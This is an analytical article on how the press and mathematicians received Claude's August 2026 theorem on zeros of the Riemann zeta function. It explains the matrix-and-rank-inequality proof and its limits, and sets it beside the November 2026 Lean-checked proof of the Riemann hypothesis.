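| 凤凰网, article by APPSO | 11 August | Claude failed, but mathematicians were stunned | Headline | A higher bound closely related to the hypothesis |
| 凤凰网, article by AI寒武纪, also on Wallstreetcn | 11 August | Breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis | Fourth paragraph | A breakthrough, then unexpected progress on a related problem |
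| Techgear.gr | 11 August | Historic mathematical achievement | Summary, which says not "fully" proved | Significant progress on the hypothesis |
| Europa Press | August | Significant advance in a great unsolved problem | Headline, from the word "unsolved" | A significant advance |
| Howlett, Scientific American | 12 August | Anthropic's AI did not solve the problem | Headline | Significant progress on a related problem |
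| TechSpot | 13 August | Claude tried and found something new instead | Headline by implication, then first paragraph | A step forward on a related problem |
| Channel Insider, reprinting eWeek | 17 August | Breakthrough on a 167-year-old problem | Third paragraph | A breakthrough, and a "potentially new" result |
| Huxiu | 2026 | Claude failed, but improved a bound dormant for decades | Headline | A new lower bound |
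| Axios | 8 September | AI is changing mathematics | By implication, from "Riemann-related bound" | A major improvement on decades-old work on the hypothesis |

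## What mathematicians said about its significance

In August, reporters who quoted a mathematician on the theorem quoted James Maynard of Oxford or Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both spoke to Scientific American within two days of the announcement, and Howlett's article mentions no tie between either of them and Anthropic. Over the following weeks, other specialists analyzed the proof in detail and gave their opinions of it in research papers. Their opinions are better informed but got much less coverage, and one of these specialists is distinctly less impressed.

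### Maynard on the idea, the hypothesis and the company

Maynard is about as well qualified to judge the result as anyone outside the small group whose work Claude used. He holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and co-wrote the 2024 theorem on zeros far from the critical line.

He told Howlett that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea", which the result "seems to provide", and that it "seems" the AI has made a "genuinely interesting mathematical contribution". But he said without hedging that even a great optimist would see "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis".

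That difference makes sense after two days. To be sure that an idea is new, an expert has to read the paper closely and know what everyone else has tried, but the type of theorem is enough to tell them that it won't rule out every exception. Maynard was also talking about one family of methods and did not say how long a proof by other methods would take, so the November proof does not by itself show that he was wrong.

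He also called the company's post "remarkably restrained in avoiding overhyping and giving due credit to various previous works". Howlett presents this praise in the context of complaints that AI companies pass off human results as their models' own, so the standard of comparison was low.

Maynard's praise of Anthropic's post was slightly too generous about credit, because the version he praised left out Farzad Aryan. When Howlett's article came out, the post credited a paper by Enrico Bombieri and named four mathematicians (Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh) who had freed Hugh Montgomery's techniques from the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan's omission mattered because the version of Claude's paper that Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman put out under their own names lists him first among the sources of its analytic inputs. Anthropic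 seems to have corrected the post quickly. A later version names Aryan ahead of the other four, in two places, though its changelog, dated 13 August, mentions a revised paper but not the added name.

The physics blogger 4gravitons, who has experience of trying to excite the public without annoying experts, agreed with Maynard about the tone. *Better Bounds* (2026), published on 14 August, calls the release "impressively careful". But the post repeats Anthropic's loose phrase about zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. It also describes the proof as the one success among about six hundred tries, when all 650 ideas in the first session failed. Even a friendly, technically trained reader could come away from the release with some details wrong.

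### Sutherland on the machine

Howlett quoted Sutherland, a number theorist, as saying that AI can do interesting research, and not only solve problems "that are fed into it". The quoted remark is about the kind of work that produced the theorem, not how good the theorem is.

Sutherland's description seems right. Nobody had asked Claude for this theorem, and although a sceptic might say that it had only moved to an easier question after failing at a hard one, mathematicians do the same all the time in their research. Sutherland also called the result "further" evidence, which implies that he had already seen some.

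Sutherland's phrase "interesting mathematical research" is measured praise compared with an older remark of his about AI and the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, which Howlett linked to, reports that Sutherland said during a coffee break that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". He added that if that happened, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems".

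Three months after the August theorem, there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. In the remarks Howlett printed, neither Sutherland nor Maynard treated the August theorem as a sign that a proof was near.

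### Specialists who worked through the proof

Youness Lamzouri, who works on this subject at the University of Lorraine in France, called Claude's theorem a "breakthrough" in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026). He was much less enthusiastic about its proof, which he called "technically intricate", and wrote that its main mechanism "is not immediately transparent". He produced a simpler proof in about a month.

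The two proofs give a fair idea of what he meant. Claude's builds a matrix, a square table of numbers, with roughly as many rows as there are zeros under study. It then computes two totals from the matrix, separates the part that comes from simple zeros on the line, and applies an inequality from linear algebra to get a lower limit on how many such zeros there are. Lamzouri dropped the matrix and proved one inequality directly. If *N* is the number of zeros in the range, then

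(simple zeros on the line) ≥ 2*N* − *S*,

where *S* is a sum over all pairs of zeros, with a weight that depends on the difference between the two. The version of Montgomery's theorem that doesn't assume the hypothesis puts *S* at about 1.3275*N* for the best choice of weight, which leaves 0.6725*N*. Both proofs lead to the same optimisation problem, so they give the same percentage.

Lamzouri also used the simpler argument to prove two estimates that are not in Claude's paper. The first is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. The second is that the share of zeros that are simple or the share that are on the line, whichever is larger, is at least 83.62%. That another mathematician could extend the theorem so soon is evidence of its value.

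Lamzouri's paper also supports Maynard's view that the problem needed a new idea. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had already reached two thirds by assuming that all the zeros lie in a very narrow strip around the line. They needed a weight whose real part is never negative at the differences that can occur between zeros. Removing the assumption in the same way would require a weight whose real part is never negative anywhere on the complex plane, and Lamzouri points out that the only suitable functions with this property are constants. A cleverer choice of weight would therefore not have worked. The solution was to let individual terms be negative and control their total.

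Lamzouri also spoke to Benjamin Skuse for Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*, which came out on 1 October. He compared the theorem to an archaeological find in which "you bring in big machines and they extract a treasure", whereas people usually dig carefully because they want to understand how it came to be there. The comparison is flattering to his own paper, which is the careful dig, though his proof is shorter. But Claude had already proved the theorem, and it is much easier to look for a neat proof when you know that a theorem is true.

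Andrew Pearce-Crump (2026), in *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros*, focused more on the result's place in the history of the problem. Atle Selberg, Norman Levinson and F. V. Atkinson had each provided an earlier way to prove that a positive share of the zeros lie on the line. Pearce-Crump calls these methods local because each uses a specially built function to detect the zeros. The route through Montgomery's work is global because it uses all the zeros in the range at once. On this account, Montgomery had most of the argument in 1973 and needed the hypothesis only for the last step, and Claude's proof completed that step without the hypothesis.

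Pearce-Crump has a small stake in the older methods, since the paper uses Selberg's method to prove that at least 6.78% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Pearce-Crump concedes that this is far below the record, but defends the method as one for related functions where the others may not be available. This is a useful corrective to the headlines, because a higher percentage for the zeta function doesn't make every other approach obsolete.

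In its post, Anthropic largely agrees with the specialists about which new idea made the difference, though its language is grand for a linear-algebra argument. It credits Claude with the "courage to treat the entire space", positive and negative parts together.

### "26 years before Claude"

Zimeng Ye was the least impressed specialist. Ye's paper, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026), is dated 16 November, four days before Alpöge announced the full proof. According to Ye, the two key ingredients of Claude's argument are both more than two decades old: Bombieri's way of counting positive and negative directions, and M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu's form of Montgomery's theorem, which does not need the Riemann hypothesis.

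Both papers were finished at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Bombieri was lecturing on his in the spring of 2000 while Murty and Zaharescu were completing theirs. Ye says someone could have combined the two papers at the time and proved the theorem "26 years before Claude", and gives a proof based on them.

Ye makes a good case that the ingredients were old, but we can infer less from this about how hard the discovery was. Ye already knew that the theorem was true and which papers to combine. The mathematicians who wrote those papers evidently did not see the connection, and Zaharescu later helped set the five-twelfths record by a different method. In Ye's account, experts had both pieces available for a quarter of a century, so Claude was not simply quick to use a recent result. This makes the theorem look less deep but finding it more impressive.

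Joining two known tools often counts as an idea in mathematics, so Maynard and Ye don't necessarily contradict each other. Ye's point is also consistent with Anthropic's account, which said from the start that Claude had combined earlier results. The new criticism is that one of the ingredients is older than the company's credits suggest, because neither version of the post mentions Murty and Zaharescu.

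Ye and Pearce-Crump also differ on whom to credit for the theorem. Ye writes that Alpöge and Furman raised the bound "using Claude", which makes Claude sound like their tool, while Pearce-Crump writes that Claude discovered the proof "autonomously".

### Follow-up work and missing verdicts

People began trying to improve the number almost at once. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites two tiny gains: a bound of more than 67.3% in a public repository dated 11 August, one day after the announcement, and 67.345129% in a preprint of 30 August. It also cites an item dated 17 August with 79.62% in its title, but Lamzouri's September history of the problem leaves that item out, which is a reason for caution about calling the figure a record. This activity is better evidence of interest in the result than of its importance, because a new record tempts people to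 make small improvements.

Brian Conrey and Goldston, who examined the paper for Anthropic, could have given especially useful opinions. Conrey proved in 1989 that more than two fifths of the zeros are simple and on the critical line. Goldston had an even closer interest, since he and Suriajaya were working with Montgomery's method in *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (2025) less than nine months before the announcement. Anthropic thanked both men but quoted neither. Lamzouri also thanks them, along with Suriajaya, for comments on his own work. These acknowledgements show that the people thanked had read the work, but not what they thought of it.

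The notice for Conrey's (2026) March lecture on zeros on the critical line ends with a statement that there would be no discussion of whether AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis. The notice came five months before Claude's theorem, so it is not an assessment of that result.

### How the opinions travelled

Howlett and Skuse interviewed mathematicians. Other writers borrowed quotations, worked from research papers or relied on Anthropic.

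| Report | Date (2026) | Mathematicians quoted | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPSO, on 凤凰网 | 11 August | None | Anthropic's announcement |
| Howlett | 12 August | Maynard and Sutherland | Interviews |
| TechSpot | 13 August | Maynard and Sutherland | Scientific American |
| Channel Insider | 17 August | None | Anthropic's announcement |
| 新智元, on 凤凰网 | 6 September | Lamzouri and Terence Tao | Lamzouri's paper, posts by the company Axiom, and an earlier remark attributed to Tao |
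| Axios | 8 September | Sutherland | The remark Scientific American had printed |
| Live Science | 1 October | Lamzouri | Interview |

Some outlets slightly changed the remarks they borrowed. TechSpot said that Maynard made his first comment to Scientific American, but introduced "no pathway" and Sutherland's remark with only "says", as if both men had spoken to TechSpot. Axios wrote that, according to Sutherland, Claude's work "showed" that AI is capable of interesting research. Sutherland had called it "further evidence" of that, a weaker claim which implies that earlier results were also evidence.

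Channel Insider did not include any mathematician's opinion. Like APPSO, it named the four mathematicians who had examined the paper, and readers can easily mistake such a list for endorsements.

The worst distortion came from an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元. 凤凰网 published it under a headline saying that human mathematicians had verified Claude's "biggest breakthrough" on the hypothesis. The writer drew on Lamzouri's paper and on social media posts by Axiom, a company whose own AI had translated his proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom praised the elegance and human taste of Lamzouri's argument.

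新智元 presented this as a contest between human and machine. It changed Lamzouri's "technically intricate" to a proof so ugly that mathematicians fell silent when they saw it, and claimed his intuition told him that truth should not look so bloated. Lamzouri's paper contains nothing like this. For support, the writer cited an earlier complaint, which he attributed to Terence Tao, that such AI proofs are very hard to follow and take a long time to digest. The article also said that only the last 32.75% of the Riemann hypothesis remains, although APPSO had warned against that exact calculation on the same portal less than four weeks earlier.

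## Whether the result brought the Riemann hypothesis closer

In August, Howlett wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, while Elpidis reported significant progress on it. "Closer" can mean that the theorem or its method is a step on some route to a proof, or that a proof will arrive sooner than people had expected. A proof arrived within months, but by a route that did not include the August theorem.

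### Why 100% is not the same as all

The first million whole numbers include 1,000 perfect squares, from 1 × 1 to 1,000 × 1,000, or one number in a thousand. The first trillion include a million squares, or one in a million. The share keeps falling towards zero, so in the limit 100% of whole numbers are not squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

Percentages of zeros work the same way. If the zeros were numbered by height and those off the critical line were as rare as squares among the whole numbers, 100% of the zeros would be on the line, but the hypothesis would still have infinitely many counterexamples. A single counterexample would make it false, and its effect on the count of primes would eventually be much larger than that of any zero on the line.

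A similar gap exists at the bottom of the scale. According to Lamzouri's history, G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, but the proven proportion remained 0% until 1942, when Selberg proved that a positive share of the zeros lie there.

No percentage could settle the hypothesis, but the August theorem might still have been a step towards a proof if its method could do more than raise the percentage. Whether it could depends on how the method works.

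### From the zeros to a matrix

Claude's proof handles all the zeros between heights *T* and 2*T* together. It starts from André Weil's form of the explicit formula, which is an exact identity. For a chosen test function, one side of the formula adds up a quantity computed from that function at every zero. The other side adds up a quantity computed from that function at every prime power (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and so on), plus some smooth terms that are easy to calculate. You can work out the second side without knowing where any of the zeros are.

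Claude uses about *N* test functions, where *N* is the number of zeros in the range. The functions are copies of one curve, each tuned to a different height, with the heights evenly spaced from *T* to 2*T*. The matrix has a row and a column for each function, and each entry is the sum, over the zeros, of the product of two functions' values. Weil's formula gives the same entries from the prime powers up to about *T*/2π.

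This takes surprisingly few primes. In the first version of the paper, Claude reports a test on heights from 600 to 1,200, which contain about 472 zeros. The test used 436 test functions and only the prime powers below 96. The resulting matrix agreed with one computed from the zeros to about one part in 100 million.

A symmetric matrix like this one stretches space along perpendicular directions. The amount it stretches each direction is called an eigenvalue, and if the eigenvalue is negative, the matrix also flips that direction. The matrix is a sum of pieces, one for each zero on the line and one for each pair of zeros off it.

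A zero on the line contributes what mathematicians call a positive rank-one piece, which has only one direction, with a positive eigenvalue. Claude scaled the matrix so that a simple zero on the line has an eigenvalue of 1 when no other zero interferes. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and Pearce-Crump explains that each pair contributes one positive and one negative direction. The two eigenvalues add up to 2. They are almost 2 and 0 for a pair very close to the line, and might be 3 and −1 for a pair further out.

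If every zero is on the line, there are no negative directions. Conversely, if there are no negative directions when we allow every possible test function, not only a finite family, the Riemann hypothesis holds. Claude's proof uses two totals, which can be calculated from the primes, to show that a certain number of zeros must be on the line. It does not try to rule out negative directions.

### Two totals and one inequality

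The first total is the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and also the sum of its eigenvalues. Each zero contributes 1 to it, so the trace is *N*, apart from an error that becomes negligible at great heights.

The second total is the squared size, which is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix. It equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The smooth terms in Weil's formula contribute *N* and the primes contribute *N*/3, so the squared size is 4*N*/3. This is essentially Montgomery's calculation from 1973.

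To see why these totals are informative, take a batch of 1,200 zeros and pretend that the pieces don't overlap. The trace is 1,200 and the squared size is 1,600. Could all the zeros be off the line? That would make 600 pairs. A pair with eigenvalues 2 and 0 adds 4 to the squared size, and a pair with 3 and −1 adds 10, so 600 pairs would add at least 2,400. That is too much. Simple zeros on the line add only 1 each, and the squared size can be as low as 1,600 only if there are at least 800 of them. The borderline case looks like this:

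| Kind of zero | Zeros | Added to the trace | Added to the squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 simple zeros on the line | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 200 pairs very close to the line | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Replacing the 200 pairs with 200 double zeros on the line would leave both totals unchanged, because a double zero there has an eigenvalue of 2. The proof therefore groups double zeros with the pairs and guarantees only the number of simple zeros on the line.

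Real zeros are too close together for their pieces to stay separate. When pieces overlap, you can no longer read off the eigenvalues of the whole matrix from those of the pieces. Claude's rank inequality deals with this. Let *A* be the part of the matrix that comes from simple zeros on the line, and let *B* be everything else. The rank of *A* is the number of independent directions in it, which can't exceed the number of those zeros. If *B* has at most *b* positive directions, then

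rank of *A* ≥ 2 × trace of *A* + 4 × trace of *B* − 4*b* − squared size of the whole matrix.

Most of the proof is school algebra. Squares are never negative, so expanding (*x* − 1)² and (*x* − 2)² shows that *x*² is at least 2*x* − 1 and at least 4*x* − 4. The proof applies the first bound to the eigenvalues of *A* and the second to the positive eigenvalues of *B*, then adds the results and rearranges. The negative eigenvalues of *B* only make the inequality easier to satisfy. This proves the case where *A* and *B* don't overlap, and a theorem of John von Neumann about traces extends it to the case where they overlap.

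The rest is bookkeeping. The traces of *A* and *B* add up to *N*, so the first two terms on the right come to 4*N* minus twice the trace of *A*. Each simple zero on the line adds at most 1 to the trace of *A*, and each positive direction in *B* uses up at least two zeros. The trace of *A* plus 2*b* is therefore at most *N*, and taking away twice that amount costs at most 2*N*. Taking away the squared size leaves

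4*N* − 2*N* − 4*N*/3 = 2*N*/3.

For the batch of 1,200, that is 4,800 − 2,400 − 1,600 = 800. The extra half a percentage point comes from the cosine-shaped curve, which makes the squared size slightly smaller.

The guarantee is much weaker at low heights. Claude found that between heights 1,000 and 2,000, the inequality guarantees only that about 49% of the zeros are on the line, though computers have confirmed that all of them are.

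### Where the method stops

The zeros in the table match both totals exactly. Nobody thinks the real zeros look like that, but the trace and the squared size can't rule it out. No inequality that uses only those two numbers and the structure of the pieces can give more than two thirds. Changing the test functions raises the limit a little, and Claude put the limit for this general kind of argument at about 68.2%. In the revised paper, Claude disclosed that this figure, unlike the main theorem, rests partly on a numerical calculation that Lean had not checked.

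More information about the primes would raise the ceiling. Claude estimated that reaching 70% by the same route would require handling prime powers up to about *T* to the power 1.04. For 80% the exponent is 1.26, and for 90% it is 1.70. Once the calculation goes even slightly beyond *T*, it depends on how often two numbers a fixed distance apart are both prime. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood made a conjecture about this, which Claude's paper treats as out of reach. The ceiling does not apply to arguments that use other facts about the zeros, so those could prove a higher percentage.

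The right conjectures about primes would also give the sums of the third and fourth powers of the eigenvalues, which Claude calculated would raise the proportion to 13/18, or about 72%. Knowing the sums of all higher powers would raise it to 100%. Lamzouri mentions a related theorem by Goldston, Suriajaya and two colleagues, in which Montgomery's full conjecture about the spacing of zeros also leads to 100%. Neither route would prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proportion of 100% still allows exceptions as rare as the squares among the whole numbers.

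The method can't find such exceptions because it gives both totals only approximately. The errors are small compared with *N* but not compared with the number of squares up to *N*. In a stretch containing a trillion zeros, exceptions as rare as the squares would number a million at most. If that many zeros moved slightly off the line, the change in the totals would fall within the error terms. In both August versions, Claude wrote that "nothing in the method distinguishes" between two thirds and all.

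Claude gave another, shakier argument for the same conclusion. The Davenport–Heilbronn functions and certain Epstein zeta functions have a symmetry like the zeta function's, but they also have zeros off their critical lines, so the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is false for them. A method that works equally well for one of these functions can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it would also prove the false analogue. The introduction to the first version says that the inputs of Claude's proof hold for both kinds of function.

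A later remark in the same paper contradicts this. According to it, one of the estimates fails for functions of the Davenport–Heilbronn type, because they cannot be written as a product over the primes, so the method proves nothing about them. The same objection probably applies to the Epstein functions, which also lack such a product. The revision of 11 August repeats the claim in its introduction but omits the remark from its closing section. At best, this example needs more explanation than Claude gave it. The case against the method doesn't depend on this example, because the error terms already prevent the method from detecting a vanishing share of exceptions.

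In the first version, Claude concluded that the results "have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis in either direction". This is very nearly right, but the theorem did rule out one way for the hypothesis to be false. Under the old record, up to seven twelfths of the zeros could have been off the line, and under the new one at most a third can be. Nobody had found a zero off the line, though, so probably few mathematicians thought that half of them were. The revised version does not include Claude's earlier conclusion, but Claude still wrote there that the hypothesis is "out of reach of the mechanism".

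### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November, three months after examining the August result for Anthropic, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also covers its generalized form for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, described the release as odd because it contained only Lean source code and no paper.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran that code through four separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed on 21 November and that the theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checking programs accepted. Sutherland checked both the original and the shorter version.

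All the available accounts of this proof describe a method quite different from the August one. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki runs a project that maps the proof, and its online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps.

The first step concerns the difference between a weighted sum over the prime powers up to some number *y* and a smooth prediction for that sum. For *y* = 1,000,000, the sum is about 12.2 million, and the difference is less than 50 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge and Claude proved an upper limit on combinations of such differences. The limit grows very slightly faster than the square root of *y* and holds throughout certain ranges of numbers that start as far out as you like.

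The second step uses this limit to rule out zeros to the right of the critical line. Such a zero would make the difference oscillate, with swings that grow faster than the limit. Because the swings go both up and down, the difference would eventually cross the limit, so no such zero can exist. The third step uses the symmetry of the zeros to show that there are none to the left of the line either.

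In the second step of the November proof, one exception anywhere causes a contradiction. By contrast, the August method adds up contributions from all the zeros in a range, and a few exceptions don't noticeably change the totals.

The upper limit is the hard part. Alpöge traces the idea to Sergei Stepanov's argument for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. The argument depends on making a function vanish several times at the same points. A polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes five times at each of a set of points can have at most 20 such points, so each extra repetition tightens the bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition.

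Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A sum over numbers up to *X* would need about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a trillion would need about a million.

In other mathematicians' summaries, the proof depends on a bound for a prime sum. Rubinstein's main inequality limits how large a certain weighted sum over prime powers can get. He deduces the hypothesis from it with the help of two further estimates, which concern Dirichlet characters (the periodic functions used to define Dirichlet *L*-functions). Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, starts from a one-sided average of a similar sum. Neither summary mentions the August rank inequality or its count of positive directions.

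Both accounts are incomplete. In the draft of 22 November, Rubinstein reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, and Holtz says that the abstract's crucial arithmetic bound is "not derived here". These gaps cast no doubt on the proof, because the computer checks cover all of it, but they do mean that a minor lemma from August could still be somewhere in the code. A proof built around the August method, however, would look very different from the one these mathematicians describe.

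The two proofs are nevertheless related, since both translate between zeros and primes and both draw on Weil's work. The timeline that Alpöge published with his announcement begins on 6 October, and one of its early entries seems to be about showing that Weil's form is positive. The August matrix is a finite piece of the same form. Alpöge had studied that matrix closely, and he thanks, among others, his fellow examiner Furman and Jarred Sumner, the employee who had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The August work may well have influenced what he tried in October, but that is a guess, and the finished argument doesn't depend on the August work.

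The November proof also led to a better bound than the August theorem's on how many zeros are simple, the one point that the hypothesis leaves open. Lamzouri notes that H. M. Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had shown that at least 19/27 of the zeros, or 70.4%, are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Now that the hypothesis is proved, their bound holds unconditionally and exceeds the August theorem's 67.25%. The proof also improved the August paper's bound on distinct zeros. Claude had shown that at least 85.08% of the zeros would be distinct if the hypothesis were true, compared with the 83.62% it could prove without that assumption.

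### How the August statements have fared

The claim that this method does not lead close to a proof has held up very well. Claude made it in the paper, Maynard said he saw "no pathway" to the hypothesis, and Anthropic made a milder version of the claim. The best evidence was already available in August, since even a perfect version of the method would reach only 100% of the zeros, which still allows exceptions. The November proof adds a little support because it used a different method.

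Anthropic said it didn't expect "the techniques Claude used" to lead to a proof. In a sentence about mathematics, that phrase most naturally means the matrix and the rank inequality, and on that reading the company was right. The prediction looks worse if the phrase also covers setting Claude to work on a famous problem and encouraging it to keep going, although in November a number theorist was guiding the work.

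The claim that a proof was no nearer has held up less clearly. Howlett's opening line fairly described what mathematicians knew on 12 August. The theorem had not supplied a missing part of a proof, and the first dated step in Alpöge's timeline was still eight weeks away.

Many readers will have taken "no closer to a solution" to mean that the wait would be long, though Howlett gave no forecast. That conclusion was badly wrong, because the wait was 100 days. APPSO's description of the distance as immense was less accurate than Howlett's wording.

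The speed of the result also surprised specialists. On the day of the announcement, Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, described "some kind of out-of-body experience" in ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Two weeks later, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

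It was a mistake to judge how soon a proof would come by how useful the theorem was. A better clue, already available in August, was that Claude had found a new argument about these zeros without anyone telling it what to look for. By November, a specialist who had hoped since his student days to work on the hypothesis was using Claude on it. ABC News quoted a passage in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One surprising theorem was weak evidence that this would happen within the year, but it was more relevant to the timing than anything in the matrix.

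Elpidis's claim of significant progress on the hypothesis is still unsupported, because the theorem he was describing plays no known part in the proof. His enthusiasm about what the model could do for number theory seems much better justified now than it did in August.

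## How large and how new the advance was

In August, 凤凰网 reported that Claude had raised the proven proportion by 25.6 percentage points, while mathematicians had raised it by only 0.8 in the previous 37 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison starts just before the period of slowest progress. It also omits that specialists had known since the 1970s that the number Claude reached would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

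### The record since 1942

Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of the zeros lie on the critical line, but he did not give a figure. In 1974 Levinson proved that more than one third do, using a mollifier, a second function that damps the zeta function's swings near the line and makes its zeros easier to count. Every later record before Claude's came from refining Levinson's method.

| Year | Who | Proven share on the line | Gain in percentage points |
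|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Selberg | Some positive share | Not stated |
| 1974 | Levinson | More than 1/3 | At most about 33 |
| 1989 | Conrey | More than 2/5 | About 7 |
| 2011 | Bui, Conrey and Young | More than 41% | Less than 1 |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 41.73% | Less than 1 |
| 2026 | Claude | 67.25% | 25.5 |

Ye credits a mathematician named Wu with passing five twelfths independently of the 2020 group.

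凤凰网 got 25.6 by subtracting Anthropic's two rounded figures, and the unrounded figures give 25.5. The article doesn't say what figure the 37 years started from, but subtracting the mathematicians' gain of 0.8 points from 41.6 gives 40.8, which fits Conrey's "more than two fifths" of 1989. Starting from exactly two fifths would make their gain 1.7 points, about twice as much.

Claude's theorem covers only zeros that are both simple and on the line, and the record for those was lower. Lamzouri gives it as 40.75%, so the gain for these zeros was 26.5 percentage points. In the revised paper, Claude listed five twelfths as the record for simple zeros too, which made the advance look slightly smaller than it was. For distinct zeros, Claude seems to have made the advance look larger than it was. It compared its 83.62% with an old record of 66.03%, but Lamzouri cites a theorem of Ki and Lee that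 already gave more than 70%.

The choice of 1989 matters more than the rounding. Between 1974 and 2020 mathematicians gained about 8.4 points, most of them in Conrey's step. Levinson's step was probably bigger than Claude's. Selberg's own constant was small, and even the version of his method that Pearce-Crump optimised in 2026 reaches only 6.78%, more than 26 points below Levinson's result. A fair description of Claude's result would have been "the largest jump in half a century".

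### What the points leave out

Selberg's theorem may have raised the bound by less than one percentage point, yet Lamzouri calls it a "fundamental breakthrough" because it got the bound above zero. The size of an increase is a poor guide to how hard it was to achieve or how useful the result is.

The size of Claude's jump depends heavily on how many primes the calculation can use. Suppose it uses the prime powers up to (*T*/2π) to the power λ, where *T* is the height of the zeros. In the first version of the paper Claude shows that the flat test function then gives a proportion of

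2 − 1/λ − λ/3.

At λ = 1 this is two thirds. At λ = 3/4 it is five twelfths, so the same idea would only have tied the old record, and below about λ = 0.55 it would have proved nothing. Claude needed estimates for sums over primes that work all the way up to λ = 1, and others had already established them.

The same argument gives a much smaller improvement for a close relative of the zeta function. Number theorists often work with ξ, a rescaled version of zeta that has the same nontrivial zeros. Claude applied the method to the derivative of ξ and raised the share of its zeros known to be simple and on the line from 79.87% to 86.86%. That gain of 7 points is about a quarter of the gain for zeta. For zeros that are on the line but not necessarily simple, there was no gain, because Wu had already proved 86.96%. The idea is the same in both cases, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of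 how clever it is.

*On the Imaginary Part of ζ'/ζ* (Aryan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had meanwhile released an AI-generated proof that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. That theorem adds nothing to the percentage of zeros known to lie on the critical line, but it tells us more about primes than Claude's theorem does, because it limits how large the fluctuations in their distribution can be and Claude's does not.

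### What specialists already had

Montgomery reached two thirds in 1973 by adding up a weight over all pairs of zeros. The weight depends on the distance between the two zeros and is 1 when a zero is paired with itself. For 1,200 zeros, the primes fix the total at about 1,600.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no pair has a negative weight, so the pairs at distance zero total at most 1,600. A simple zero makes one such pair. A double zero counts as two zeros but makes four pairs, or two per zero, and a triple zero makes three per zero. The 1,200 zeros make at least one pair each, which leaves room for at most 400 extra pairs from multiple zeros. So at most 400 zeros can be multiple, and at least 800 must be simple.

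Montgomery's total does not depend on the hypothesis, because it comes from the primes. He needed the hypothesis only to know that he could drop the other pairs. If some zeros are off the line, the distances between zeros become complex numbers and some weights can be negative. The 1,600 might then be what remains of a much larger sum after a lot of cancellation.

According to Aryan, zeros off the line at first seemed easy to detect, but clusters of zeros can hide them. For a lone pair with real parts 0.4 and 0.6, his formula gives a weight between the two of about 8 at height 10¹² and about 500 at height 10²⁴, so a few such pairs would soon push the total past its limit. But zeros on the line that are close to an off-line pair can contribute negative terms, and enough of them can cancel the large positive one. Aryan calls this the clustering barrier.

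Mathematicians had been working towards that barrier for about a decade:

- **Aryan** noticed around 2017 that a version of Montgomery's identity holds without the hypothesis. In a paper published in 2022 he showed that two thirds of the zeros are simple if few enough zeros lie far from the line.
- **Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh** extended Montgomery's full theorem to zeros anywhere in the strip in 2024. Their two-thirds theorem for zeros in a very narrow strip followed a year later. At height 10¹², the strip reaches only about 0.006 to either side of the line.
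- **Goldston and Suriajaya** then clarified why the argument breaks down further out. They identified the negative terms as the remaining obstacle and asked in print what would follow if someone could remove the hypothesis from Montgomery's proof.

In 2000, Bombieri showed that the number of negative directions of Weil's quadratic form equals the number of pairs of zeros off the critical line, but he did not connect this with Montgomery's total.

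The question, the target and most of the tools were in print before Claude started. Claude's five sixths for distinct zeros also matches what Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek obtained in 1998 by assuming the hypothesis. The gap of 25.5 points is the difference between the limits of two older methods, one of which had needed an unproved assumption until August.

### What Claude added

In its first paper, Claude describes the new ingredient as "a linear-algebraic reading of their pair-correlation sum", which is the matrix argument from the last section. Claude reached the result in two stages, so readers can use the paper's history of the proof to estimate how much of the gain came from combining known results and how much from something new.

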